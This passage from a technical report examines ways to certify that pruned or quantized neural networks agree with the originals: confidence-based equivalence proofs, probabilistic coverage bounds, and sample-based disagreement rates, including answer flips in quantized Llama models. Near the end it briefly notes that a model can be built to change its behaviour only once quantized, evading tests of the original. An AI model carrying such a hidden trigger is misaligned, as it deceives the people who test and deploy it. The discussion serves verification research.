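(1 − δ) · e^(zₖ) ≥ δ · (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes).

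Every term in that sum is positive, so the inequality also holds for each rival class j alone. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

zₖ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

Where f is at least 90% confident (δ = 0.9), its top score leads every other score by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.197. ε-equivalence guarantees that both networks choose the same class wherever this lead exceeds 2ε, so any certificate with ε below 1.098 is enough for these inputs. The certificate must bound every score, whereas those from NeuroDiff and QEBVerif bound only one.

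Applied in reverse, the rule converts a proven ε into a confidence threshold. For example, if the scores of Huang and colleagues' digit network feed a softmax, their proofs for ε = 3 guarantee that both networks choose the same class wherever its confidence is at least 0.998.

VeryDiff can often prove more than this rule can. It uses the linear program from above with m = ln(δ/(1 − δ)), so the top class must lead by at least m in f but only has to score at least as high as the others in f′. If compression raises all of a network's scores by 2, the smallest valid ε is 2 and the rule fails at δ = 0.9, but the program can take into account that the lead has not changed.

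In the original example, with f = (10h, 5) and f′ = (9h, 5), class 1 leads by 2.197 in f only if h is at least 0.72. Tracking the difference shows that h is the same in both networks, so class 1 leads by at least 1.48 in f′. With separate symbols, the program must allow h to be 0.72 in f and 0.22 in f′, where class 1 would trail by 3.02. The proof now succeeds only if the program tracks the difference, even though these two networks are not Top-1 equivalent.

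### Inputs below the threshold that the program also covers

A confidence of at least 0.9 implies a score at least 2.197 higher than that of every other class, but with more than two classes, a lead of 2.197 does not guarantee a confidence of 0.9. If five classes have scores (2.197, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first class leads each of the others by 2.197, but its confidence is only 9/(9 + 4) = 9/13, or about 0.69. The linear program includes an input with these scores, although the property does not cover it.

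Teuber and colleagues prove that with n classes the lowest confidence the program can admit is

δ / (δ(2 − n) + n − 1).

For two classes this equals δ, so nothing extra gets in. The table gives the values for five classes.

| Threshold δ | Required lead | ε that guarantees the same class | Lowest confidence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | below 1.098 | 0.692 |
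| 0.99 | 4.595 | below 2.297 | 0.961 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | below 3.453 | 0.996 |

The extra inputs do not make the proof unsound, because if the program finds no disagreement among the larger set, there is none among the inputs that reach δ. But they can prevent the tool from proving a true claim. Suppose the networks disagree on an input with confidence 0.75 where f leads every rival by more than 2.197. The claim for δ = 0.9 could still be true, yet the program's maximum will be positive in every box that contains this input. Splitting the region cannot remove the problem, because the input satisfies the program's constraints.

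At δ = 0.5, the required lead is 0, so the program is the same as the one for plain Top-1 equivalence. With five classes, a tool that uses this program at this threshold has to prove agreement on every input in the region, including those with a confidence of 0.2.

### The earlier approximation of softmax

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) had already used softmax confidence to make a property provable over a whole input space. They compared one network's answers on two inputs. Their robustness property requires that if the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold, every input within a set distance gets the same class. They used Marabou, which handles only functions made of straight pieces, so they had to replace softmax with such a function.

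1. They rewrote the confidence in class i as a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the score zᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(zⱼ) over the other classes.
2. That logarithm lies between the largest rival score and the largest rival score plus ln(n − 1), so they replaced it with these two bounds. The printed lower bound on softmax adds ln(n − 1) where it should subtract it, although the error formula is correct.
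3. They approximated the sigmoid with 35 line segments, each within 0.005 of the true curve.

The total error in the confidence can reach (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2v₀, where v₀ is the error of the segments. To certify a threshold safely, Athavale and colleagues subtract this error from it and run the analysis at the lower value. The error does not shrink as the threshold rises. With five classes it is about 0.34, so certifying 0.99 requires an analysis at about 0.65. For the same threshold, the single lead constraint of Teuber and colleagues admits no confidence below 0.961. Teuber and colleagues prove that their largest error over all thresholds equals the older error with perfect segments (v₀ = 0). For five classes, this largest error is one third and occurs at the threshold δ = 2/3.

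The imprecision left one of the older experiments partly unresolved. Athavale and colleagues trained a network with three outputs on COMPAS data, which come from a commercial tool that judges use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. They tested whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change the prediction. At a confidence threshold of 0.999, Marabou took almost three hours to prove that it could not. At 0.99 it returned a counterexample, but the network's real confidence on that input was only 0.969, so the question remained open for thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999. With three classes and δ = 0.99, the newer constraint rules out every input with confidence below 0.980. It would therefore have excluded that counterexample, though others might still exist.

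Athavale and colleagues say their method is limited to networks with two to five outputs, because the error grows with the number of outputs. For ten classes, the error exceeds 0.5. The newer constraint also weakens as classes are added, but raising δ compensates for this. With ten classes, it admits inputs with confidence as low as 0.5 at δ = 0.9, and as low as 0.917 at δ = 0.99.

### The particle-jet experiment

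The main test of δ-Top-1 equivalence used the particle-jet classifiers for the Large Hadron Collider from an earlier section. The collider produces data faster than ordinary computers can process it, so custom hardware has to discard most events in real time. A network on that hardware must be very small, which is a reason to prune it.

Teuber and colleagues trained four networks to sort jets into five classes. Three had two hidden layers, with 20, 40 or 80 neurons each, and the fourth had four layers of 20. They removed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the neurons and retrained each smaller network for either a tenth of a pass or one full pass through the training data. This gave 40 compressed networks, which they tested on five boxes at eight thresholds: 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and so on up to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

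VeryDiff certified 77 of the 173 claims that had no known counterexample, while α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, certified 18. On the claims that both tools certified, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 324.5× and its largest was 11,274×.

| | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Claims certified | 77 | 18 |
| Share of the 173 claims without a known counterexample | 45% | 10% |

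The median speedup is based on at most 18 claims. Teuber and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread, with settings adapted from those recommended for ACAS Xu. They also had to join the two networks into one and add a layer with 25 outputs to express the property. A graphics processor or better-tuned settings might narrow the gap.

The 77 certificates are not independent, because a proof for one threshold also covers every higher threshold, and a proof for one box also covers every smaller box. Proving one network at δ = 0.9 on the largest box would establish 35 of the 1,600 claims. The 200 claims at δ = 0.5 were the hardest for VeryDiff to prove, because they reduce to plain Top-1 equivalence.

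α,β-CROWN certified at least one claim for only 10 of the 40 networks. On seven of these, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a lower confidence threshold δ, which is a stronger guarantee. On the other three, both tools succeeded only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. To reach that confidence, the top class must lead every other class by about 16.1, so those three certificates may cover very few jets.

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without tracking differences. On claims that both versions settled, tracking made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster at δ = 0.99, but the gain shrank as δ approached 1. This fits the argument about slack, because a very large required lead can make up for loose bounds computed separately for each network. At δ = 0.5 there is no slack to absorb a difference between the networks, so tracking should help most at thresholds between 0.5 and 1.

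Tracking also helped with a second set of classifiers, which distinguish two varieties of rice using seven measurements of a grain. With two classes, the constraint on confidence is exact, so none of the remaining imprecision comes from softmax.

### What miscalibration does to the guarantee

A compressed network can satisfy the property merely because the reference network is rarely confident. In the example, the reference network's top class never leads by more than 5, so the network's confidence never exceeds 0.994. At δ = 0.999, every compressed network therefore passes, including one that always chooses class 2, so a valid certificate gives no information about f′.

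Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own property. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that a separate field of research studies calibration, which means matching a network's confidence to how often it is right. Teuber and colleagues cite this reply and also argue, as mentioned earlier, that the engineer already trusts f.

The certificate holds even if f is miscalibrated, because the two networks choose the same class wherever f's confidence is at least δ. But miscalibration affects which inputs the certificate covers and how reliable f is on them.

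For a two-class network, a certificate at δ = 0.9 covers inputs on which f's top score leads by at least 2.197. If f is overconfident and its scores have to be halved to make its confidence accurate, that lead corresponds to a true confidence of 0.75, so a fallback that takes over below a reported 0.9 would let through decisions that are wrong a quarter of the time. If f is underconfident and its scores have to be doubled, the certificate covers only inputs with a true confidence of at least 0.988. Scaling all the scores doesn't change any classification, so the engineer can convert the certificate's threshold to a true confidence without a new proof, as long as the certificate includes the required lead as well as δ.

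Calibration doesn't fully answer the objection, because engineers measure it on average over a data set, while the certificate covers every point in a box. Many of those points may be combinations of measurements unlike anything in the data, and a network calibrated on average can still be confidently wrong on them.

Calibration also doesn't determine how many real inputs reach the threshold. If a jet classifier with 75% accuracy is calibrated, its average confidence is 75%. Since its confidence is never below 20%, at most 69% of jets can have confidence near 100%, and the share that reaches 1 − 10⁻⁷ is probably far smaller. An engineer can estimate this share by running f on representative inputs and counting how many lie in the certified box and reach δ.

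## Certifying a stated share of the inputs with propagated bounds

Quantitative verification calculates a guaranteed share of the inputs for which a claim holds, such as the coverage γ, instead of proving the claim for all of them. SimCert, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, does this for compressed networks. It starts from layer-by-layer bounds like NeuroDiff's and then treats the input as random.

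### From linear bounds to a share

1. SimCert propagates linear formulas through both networks, with zero-padding for pruned neurons, until it has two formulas that enclose the output difference: L(x) ≤ f(x) − f′(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the region.
2. It assumes that the inputs are independent and follow a known distribution. Each formula is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so its mean and variance are easy to calculate. If input i is uniform over a range of width wᵢ and has weight cᵢ in U, then the mean of U is its value at the centre of the box, and its variance is Σ cᵢ²wᵢ²/12.
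3. The slack t is ε minus the mean of U. A concentration inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives an upper limit p_U on the probability that U(x) exceeds ε.
4. The same calculation for L gives a limit p_L on the probability that L(x) falls below −ε.
5. The difference can leave the tolerance only if one of these two things happens, so γ is at least 1 − p_U − p_L.

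SimCert also computes an upper bound on the coverage by excluding the inputs that certainly break the tolerance, which are those where L(x) is above ε or U(x) is below −ε. The two bounds give an interval for γ. If the interval is too wide, the tool can split the region and combine the results for the parts. Alternatively, the engineer can fix γ, and the tool searches for the largest certified radius.

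The definition applies to a single output. ACAS Xu has five scores, and the exceptions for each could be different inputs, so 99.99% coverage for each score guarantees only 99.95% for all five together.

### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Both inequalities apply to a sum Z of independent terms, here one for each input. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each term:

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/R²), where R² = Σ cᵢ²wᵢ².

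In words, a large deviation becomes exponentially unlikely as t grows relative to the combined ranges. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ²:

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where M limits how far the quantity can deviate from its mean. A small variance makes a large deviation less likely than the ranges alone suggest. Comparing the two exponents shows that Bernstein's bound is tighter when

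σ² < R²/4 − Mt/3.

Li and colleagues expect this condition to hold often because f and f′ are similar, so their difference has a low variance. But similarity also shrinks the ranges, and for uniform inputs σ² is exactly one third of R²/4 however similar the networks are. The advantage therefore comes from the assumed distribution, and would be larger for inputs that cluster near the centre of their ranges.

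### How much the inequalities give away

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with one input x, uniform between −1 and 1, the bounds L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45 and U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40, and a tolerance of ε = 0.5. The difference could be as low as −0.54, at x = −1, so a worst-case proof fails.

The mean of U is 0.40, leaving a slack of 0.1, and the mean of L is −0.45, leaving a slack of 0.05. Since both formulas are straight lines, we can also easily find the exact probabilities. U never exceeds 0.43, and L falls below −0.5 only where x is below −0.556, which is 22.2% of the range.

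| Calculation | Limit on P(U > 0.5) | Limit on P(L < −0.5) | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.004 | 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | 0.021 | 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

The paper calls the step from 0.139 to 0.236 an improvement of 11.3%, which is the relative reduction in the uncovered share. The guaranteed coverage rises by 70%. The same two lines support a coverage of 0.778, so Bernstein's inequality recovers only a small part of what Hoeffding's loses. Both inequalities are loose because they must hold for every distribution with the same ranges or variance, including those that put far more weight at the extremes.

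For U, Bernstein's bound is worse than Hoeffding's because the slack is large compared with the range. A worst-case check would have shown that U cannot exceed 0.5, so an implementation should make that check first and set p_U to zero.

The true coverage in this example is unknown, because the paper gives only the bounds. But in the two-input example from the first section, we know that f and f′ stay within ε = 1.5 on about 88.5% of the box. The differential bounds there are L = −0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ and U = −0.1x₁. With these bounds, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 22% coverage, and Bernstein's guarantees 31% or 39%, depending on the choice of M explained below. Calculating the coverage directly from the same bounds gives 87.5%, so almost all of the gap between the guaranteed and true coverage comes from the inequalities rather than the linear bounds.

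Direct calculation also works with more inputs. PROVEN, the method that SimCert extends, offers it as an option when there are few inputs. It convolves the distributions of the separate terms to get the exact distribution of their sum. For uniform inputs, a formula with one term for each corner also gives the volume that a plane cuts off a box. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so the formula has only 32 terms, and SimCert doesn't need either inequality there.

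### Which M the formula needs

Li and colleagues define M as the largest deviation of the whole formula from its mean. This definition is valid, but it cannot prove high coverage. If U can exceed ε anywhere in the region, the slack t is smaller than M. The exponent is then below 1.5, and the limit on the failure probability stays above 22%. To reach 0.01%, t would have to be more than six times M, but then U would never exceed ε and a worst-case proof would have succeeded.

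The radii the paper reports at 99.99% coverage therefore cannot come from the printed formula. For a sum of independent terms, Bernstein's inequality also holds with a smaller M, the largest deviation that any single input contributes. In the two-input example, this version gives the 39%, against 31% for the printed one. It can also certify larger regions than a worst-case analysis, so it is the better choice for implementing SimCert.

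### Results on three sets of networks

Li and colleagues compared the widths of the coverage intervals from the two inequalities on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with ε set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Bernstein's intervals were narrower in nearly every case at ε = 0.01 and in most cases at ε = 0.1. Li and colleagues suggest that strict tolerances force the tool to split the region more often, which lowers the variance within each part. The paper reports these results only in a scatter plot, without interval widths, so they do not establish that any of the networks reaches a particular coverage.

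**Handwritten digits.** For two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the experiment varied 15 pixels and measured the average certified radius.

| Network | Coverage | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 75% | 0.05092 | 0.08276 | 62.5% |
| Three layers | 99.99% | 0.02122 | 0.03241 | 52.7% |
| Four layers | 75% | 0.02896 | 0.04619 | 59.5% |
| Four layers | 99.99% | 0.01193 | 0.01715 | 43.8% |

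The paper gives no worst-case radius for these networks, and Hoeffding's inequality is a weak baseline here. If each of the 15 pixels can move the difference by at most one unit from its mean, the total deviation is at most 15, so a slack of 15 proves the claim for every input. Hoeffding's inequality needs a slack of 16.6 just to limit the failure probability to 0.01%, and it compares even less favourably when the pixels have unequal effects. A worst-case analysis of the same linear bounds would therefore have certified every input within a radius of at least 0.02122 on the three-layer network.

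Bernstein's inequality, with M taken from a single pixel, gives a slack of 13.1. This improves on the worst case, but it is only 1.26 times better than Hoeffding's figure, and a larger radius usually loosens the linear bounds. The reported gain of 52.7% is about twice the gain this calculation gives for 15 uniform pixels. Li and colleagues may have used a distribution with a smaller variance or varied more pixels than they state. They also don't report the tolerance or the type of compression for these networks, so the figures are hard to check.

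**Pruned image classifiers.** In the third experiment, Li and colleagues did compute worst-case radii, using NeuroDiff. The network had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. They perturbed 30 randomly chosen pixels.

| Share pruned | ε | Worst-case radius | Hoeffding, 99.99% | Bernstein, 99.99% | Bernstein's gain over worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
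| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 | 16.8% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 19.3% |

The paper's discussion claims gains of at least 15.7% over the worst case and up to 16.2% over PROVEN's inequality. But its table shows a smallest gain of 8.7% over the worst case and a largest gain of 12.5% over PROVEN's inequality.

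The radii do not show how pruning affects similarity, because the tolerance grows with the pruned share. A network with 15% pruned has a larger radius than one with 5% pruned only when it is allowed a larger tolerance. The radii are also valid only if the networks were not retrained after pruning, for the reason given in the section on layer-by-layer bounds.

Accepting exceptions on 0.01% of the inputs enlarged the certified radius by 9% to 20%. An engineer has to decide whether the larger radius is worth giving up a guarantee that covers every input.

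### PROVEN, the single-network method behind SimCert

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that random noise changes a classifier's answer. It computes a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead over a rival class, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to the probability that this lower bound stays positive. Ordinary worst-case verification already produces the linear bound, so the extra calculation takes almost no time. SimCert uses the difference between two networks instead of the lead, and Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's.

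The gains varied with the tightness of the linear bounds. On a three-layer digit network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the older type of bound gave a worst-case radius of 0.02082, and requiring only 99.99% coverage raised it by 8%. A tighter type of bound gave a worst-case radius of 0.02397, which the same coverage raised by 47%, to 0.03524. On a seven-layer photograph classifier, the gain with the tighter bounds was 11%.

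Lowering the coverage further hardly helped. At 5% coverage, the digit network's radius was 0.03601, only 2% larger than at 99.99%. This is probably because random inputs cancel only in the part of the formula that depends on them. The approximations at unstable neurons also add a constant that does not depend on the inputs and is larger in deeper networks.

PROVEN can also handle correlated inputs if they follow a joint normal distribution. A weighted sum of such inputs is itself normal, so no concentration inequality is needed. However, normal noise has no upper limit, and the linear bounds hold only within a fixed radius. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation of each pixel's noise to a third of the radius, so each pixel stays within it 99.7% of the time. If the noise is independent across an image's 784 pixels and has the largest allowed standard deviation, all the pixels stay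 within the radius in only 12% of noisy images. The linear bounds may fail on the other 88%, so the formula for this case is an approximation, as Weng and colleagues indicate in their notation. A sound version would have to subtract the probability that any pixel leaves the radius.

### What the assumption of independence does

Coverage by volume satisfies SimCert's assumptions because a point chosen uniformly from a box has independent coordinates. The assumptions matter when an engineer interprets the coverage as an error rate in use.

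The components of real inputs tend to vary together. In the example with 15 pixels, a slack of 13.1 limits the failure probability to 0.01% if the pixels vary independently. Suppose instead that a change in lighting shifts all 15 by the same amount, drawn uniformly from its range. The total deviation then exceeds 13.1 with probability 6%, about 600 times the certified rate, even though each pixel still has the assumed distribution.

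Correlation has this effect because the inequalities give a small probability by relying on cancellation, since independent inputs rarely all push the difference in the same direction. The inputs of ACAS Xu are also related, because the distance, angle and speeds in an encounter change together.

### Where the exceptions can lie

Coverage limits the share of inputs that can be exceptions but not where they lie. If 0.01% of a five-dimensional region forms a single box, that box can span about 16% of every input's range, because 0.16 to the fifth power is about 0.0001. In ACAS Xu, such a box could contain every encounter in which the intruder's direction lies in a certain 57-degree sector and each of the other four inputs lies in a certain 16% of its range. A network could exceed the tolerance on every input in that box and still have a coverage of 99.99%.

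The effect is stronger with more inputs.

| Number of inputs | Share of each range spanned by a box with 0.01% of the volume |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 784 | 98.8% |

For a full digit image, coverage of 99.99% by volume still allows failure everywhere in a box that spans 98.8% of each pixel's range.

Exceptions to SimCert's certificates are likely to cluster because its bounds are linear. Exceptions can occur only where U(x) exceeds ε or L(x) falls below −ε. Each condition cuts the region with a plane, so without splitting, all possible exceptions lie in at most two pieces at the edges of the box. In the one-input example, they all lie below x = −0.556.

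The tool has the formulas for both planes, so a certificate could include them without extra work. An engineer could then check whether the device operates on the wrong side of either plane.

### Adding up the pieces instead

Other quantitative verifiers divide the region into boxes instead of using concentration inequalities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes one such tool, called PV.

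1. It bounds the network's output on a box.
2. If the property holds on the whole box, PV adds the box's probability to a lower bound. If the property fails on the whole box, PV subtracts the probability from an upper bound, which starts at 1.
3. If neither is certain, it splits the box and continues with the undecided boxes that have the highest probability.

The true probability always lies between the two bounds, without the chance of error that random tests have. However, the published version does not account for floating-point rounding. PV solved a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

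PV also doesn't require the inputs to be independent. It works with any distribution that has an exact formula for the probability that an input falls in a given box, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how some variables depend on others. For correlated normal inputs, Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent inputs into correlated ones.

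Dividing the region takes a lot of computation when the required share is high. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the splits more carefully in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Their tool samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fits a regression tree to them, so that the boxes follow the boundary. They compared it with ProbStar, which tracks sets of normally distributed inputs through a ReLU network's linear pieces. The first test measured how often nine ACAS Xu networks avoid advising "clear of conflict" in a region where that advice would be wrong. The second used two rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs.

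| | Regression trees | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: probability left undecided | 1.5% to 7.6% | 4.6% to 12.0% |
| ACAS Xu: time | 47 to 386 seconds | 145 to 747 seconds |
| Rocket landing: probability left undecided | 8% to 65% | 36% to 83% |
| Rocket landing: time | 13 to 34 seconds | 117 to 225 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable because the regression-tree tool ran on a GPU and ProbStar ran on CPUs. Plain splitting along the longest side finished none of the nine ACAS Xu problems within two hours.

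Proving 99.99% coverage requires an undecided share of at most 0.01%, but the best result in the table left at least 150 times that share undecided. The tool stopped once every undecided box had a probability of 0.001% or less, so even its best result left more than 1,500 undecided boxes. Reaching 0.01% would mean resolving nearly all of them, and they lie along the boundary, where splitting helps least.

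Another approach counts the inputs that violate a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact counting is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The paper therefore also gives a faster randomised method, whose answer is correct only with a stated probability.

Counting inputs suits quantized networks because they have a finite set of possible inputs. Downing, Eiers and colleagues built VerQ2, described in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. It follows every path through a network's integer arithmetic, including rounding and clipping, and counts the inputs that lead to each answer. They applied it to two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They let two of the measurements take any of 33 values each,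 which gave 1,089 possible inputs. One network misclassified 12 of these inputs, and the other misclassified 273 although it was more accurate on test data.

The ranking reversed over 11 such regions. On average, the first network classified 90.4% of the inputs correctly and the second 95.4%. In its worst region, the first network classified 42.7% correctly, compared with 74.9% for the second. A high share on one region is therefore weak evidence about the share on another.

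The experiments with PV, the regression trees, ProbStar and VerQ2 all concern single networks. To calculate coverage for a compressed network, an engineer could replace PV's bounding step with a differential verifier such as VeryDiff. Each box on which VeryDiff proves ε-equivalence would add its full probability to the coverage, and any exceptions would have to lie in the undecided boxes.

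## Estimating the rate of disagreement from samples

A statistical test needs only the outputs of the two networks, not their weights, which proofs and propagated bounds require. The engineer draws n inputs at random, runs both networks on each, and counts the violations, which are inputs where the outputs differ by more than ε. The count gives an upper bound, with a chosen sampling confidence of 1 − α, on the true violation rate p, the probability that a new input from the same source is a violation.

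To test Top-1 equivalence, the engineer instead counts the inputs whose predicted class changes. For δ-Top-1 equivalence, n includes only inputs on which the reference network's softmax confidence is at least δ.

### When the sample contains no violation

If the true violation rate is p, a single random input is free of violations with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all are with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the chance that a network with rate p passes by luck, and it is smaller still for networks with higher rates. Keeping it at or below α requires

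(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01% and α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4.60517/0.000100005 ≈ 46,049.4. An engineer who runs 46,050 inputs without a violation can therefore claim a rate below 0.01% with 99% confidence.

| Violation rate to rule out | Inputs at 99% confidence | Inputs at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 69,075 |
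| 0.001% | 460,515 | 690,773 |

We need ten times as many inputs to rule out a disagreement rate ten times smaller, but only 50% more to cut the chance of error tenfold.

For rare events, the number of inputs required depends heavily on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality and acknowledges that it is conservative. To show with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.01%, the inequality requires ln(1/α)/(2p²) inputs without a violation, where p is the rate and 1 − α is the confidence level. That is about 230 million inputs, 5,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

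### When a few violations occur

A violation weakens the bound but does not make the sample useless. After k violations in n inputs, the exact upper bound is the rate U that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k violations or fewer when the true rate is U. At any higher rate, so few violations would be even less likely. Statisticians call U the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

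| Violations | Upper bound after 46,050 inputs (99% confidence) | Inputs needed for a bound of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100% | 46,050 |
| 1 | 0.0144% | about 66,400 |
| 2 | 0.0183% | about 84,100 |
| 5 | 0.0285% | about 131,100 |
| 10 | 0.0437% | about 201,400 |

A larger test that allows some violations is less likely to reject a good network. If the true violation rate is 0.003%, the network has a 25% chance of passing the test that allows no violations in 46,050 inputs and a 96% chance of passing the one that allows up to ten in 201,400.

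*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact bound to control policies, warns against the usual approximations when p is close to 0. The textbook approximation adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. If the sample contains no violations, both are zero, so the bound is zero whether the sample has five inputs or 46,050.

### Checking the results along the way

These formulas assume that the engineer fixes n and the permitted number of violations in advance. If the engineer instead repeats the 46,050-input test with fresh inputs until the network passes, a network with a disagreement rate of 0.01% has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt and a 9.6% chance of passing within ten attempts.

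*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows a check after every input. It either divides the permitted error α among the planned checks or uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. The test accepts when the upper bound on the disagreement rate falls to the permitted rate, and rejects when the lower bound exceeds the permitted rate by a set margin. If neither happens within a maximum number of inputs, it returns no verdict.

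The test compared networks before and after compilation, the translation into fast code for a particular processor. Compilation reorders floating-point operations, which can change a few decisions even without quantization. Of 840 checks at a permitted rate of 0.1%, the test accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided, with a median of 13,312 inputs. The easiest cases took about 12,400 inputs at 0.1% and 128,800 at 0.01%, nearly three times as many as a test of fixed size. Cases with a disagreement rate near the permitted rate took far more. For one image classifier at 0.01%, the checks used 2 million inputs on average, and the test accepted only 1 of 50.

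### Using the largest sampled difference as ε

An engineer who has no tolerance in mind can choose one from the sample. Let ε̂ be the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on the n sampled inputs. If n satisfies the same condition as before, then with sampling confidence 1 − α, the outputs differ by more than ε̂ on at most a share p of all inputs.

To see why, let q be the smallest threshold that at most a share p of inputs exceed. The claim about ε̂ is false only if ε̂ is below q, which requires all n sampled differences to be below q. Each one is below q with probability at most 1 − p, so the probability that all n are below q is at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

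In the two-input example from the first section, 46,050 uniform samples would typically give ε̂ ≈ 1.698, just under the true maximum of 1.7. A single extreme input can make ε̂ too large to be useful, so the second-largest difference may be more useful. To use the second-largest difference for p = 0.01%, the engineer must choose it before sampling and draw about 66,400 inputs, as in the table's row for one violation.

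*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) uses a more general rule for bounds that consist of d numbers fitted to the sample. In this report's symbols, the rule is n ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/α) + d). With a separate tolerance for each of the five ACAS Xu scores, d is 5 and the rule requires about 192,100 inputs. An engineer who records only the largest of the five differences on each input needs one tolerance, and 46,050 inputs are enough.

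### What a sample leaves open

Sampling can give much tighter bounds than propagation. In the two-input example at ε = 1.5, SimCert's inequalities can guarantee at most 39% coverage, but 46,050 uniform samples would typically support a claim of 88.1% coverage with 99% confidence. Sampling also works for any network the engineer can run, regardless of size or internal structure. But the sampled bound has a probability α of being wrong, and it applies only to the distribution that produced the sample.

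The rate of disagreement can depend heavily on the distribution of the test inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault by changing the weights of one layer by 2%. This altered none of the network's decisions on 1,000 ordinary test images, but on randomly perturbed images it raised the rate of disagreement by half, from 0.025% to 0.038%. In another experiment, a real compiler bug caused disagreement on between 0% and 99% of the perturbed images, depending on which image they started from. For three of the 30 starting images, the test did not detect the bug.

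The inputs must also be independent. Successive moments of one aircraft encounter resemble each other, so 46,050 of them contain much less information than 46,050 separate encounters. *CORE-RL* therefore counts each whole episode as one trial. The software settings must also match the device's. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that running inputs one at a time instead of in batches changed 4 of 25,088 decisions by one compiled network, or 0.016%, more than the 0.01% rate in the example above.

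Even a representative sample can miss rare failures. If two networks differ greatly on one input in a million, a sample of 46,050 misses every such input 95.5% of the time. A violation rate of 0.01% may also be too high for the application. At that rate, a device that makes one decision per second could have a violation every 2.8 hours.

A low violation rate gives no protection against an attacker who searches for violations instead of drawing inputs at random. A model can also be built to change its behaviour only when somebody quantizes it. Testing the original can't reveal that change, and comparing both versions on a sample reveals it only if the sample includes inputs it affects. Checking the quantized file against a rebuild may also be inconclusive. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that honest rebuilds of a quantized model in different computing environments can differ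 slightly, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

### Changed answers in quantized language models

For large language models, nearly all the evidence comes from samples. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and several quantized versions of it on 25,282 benchmark questions. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

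| Version | Flips | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| Original, on different software or hardware | 2.40% to 2.76% | +0.01 to +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 4.45% | −0.11 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 12.63% | −1.73 |

The FP8 version lost no measurable accuracy, but it flipped about one answer in eleven. If the benchmark questions were a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use, the exact bound would put its flip rate below about 9.1% with 99% confidence. They are not, so this figure applies only to questions like those in the benchmark.

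Kübler and colleagues do not regard flips as a fault in themselves. They test whether losses make up significantly more than half of the flips, which suits someone who wants the compressed model to be as accurate as the original. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to carry over earlier tests of particular behaviours, because that requires the answers to stay the same. Even the flip rate understates the disagreement that matters here, since it leaves out questions that both versions answer wrongly in different ways.

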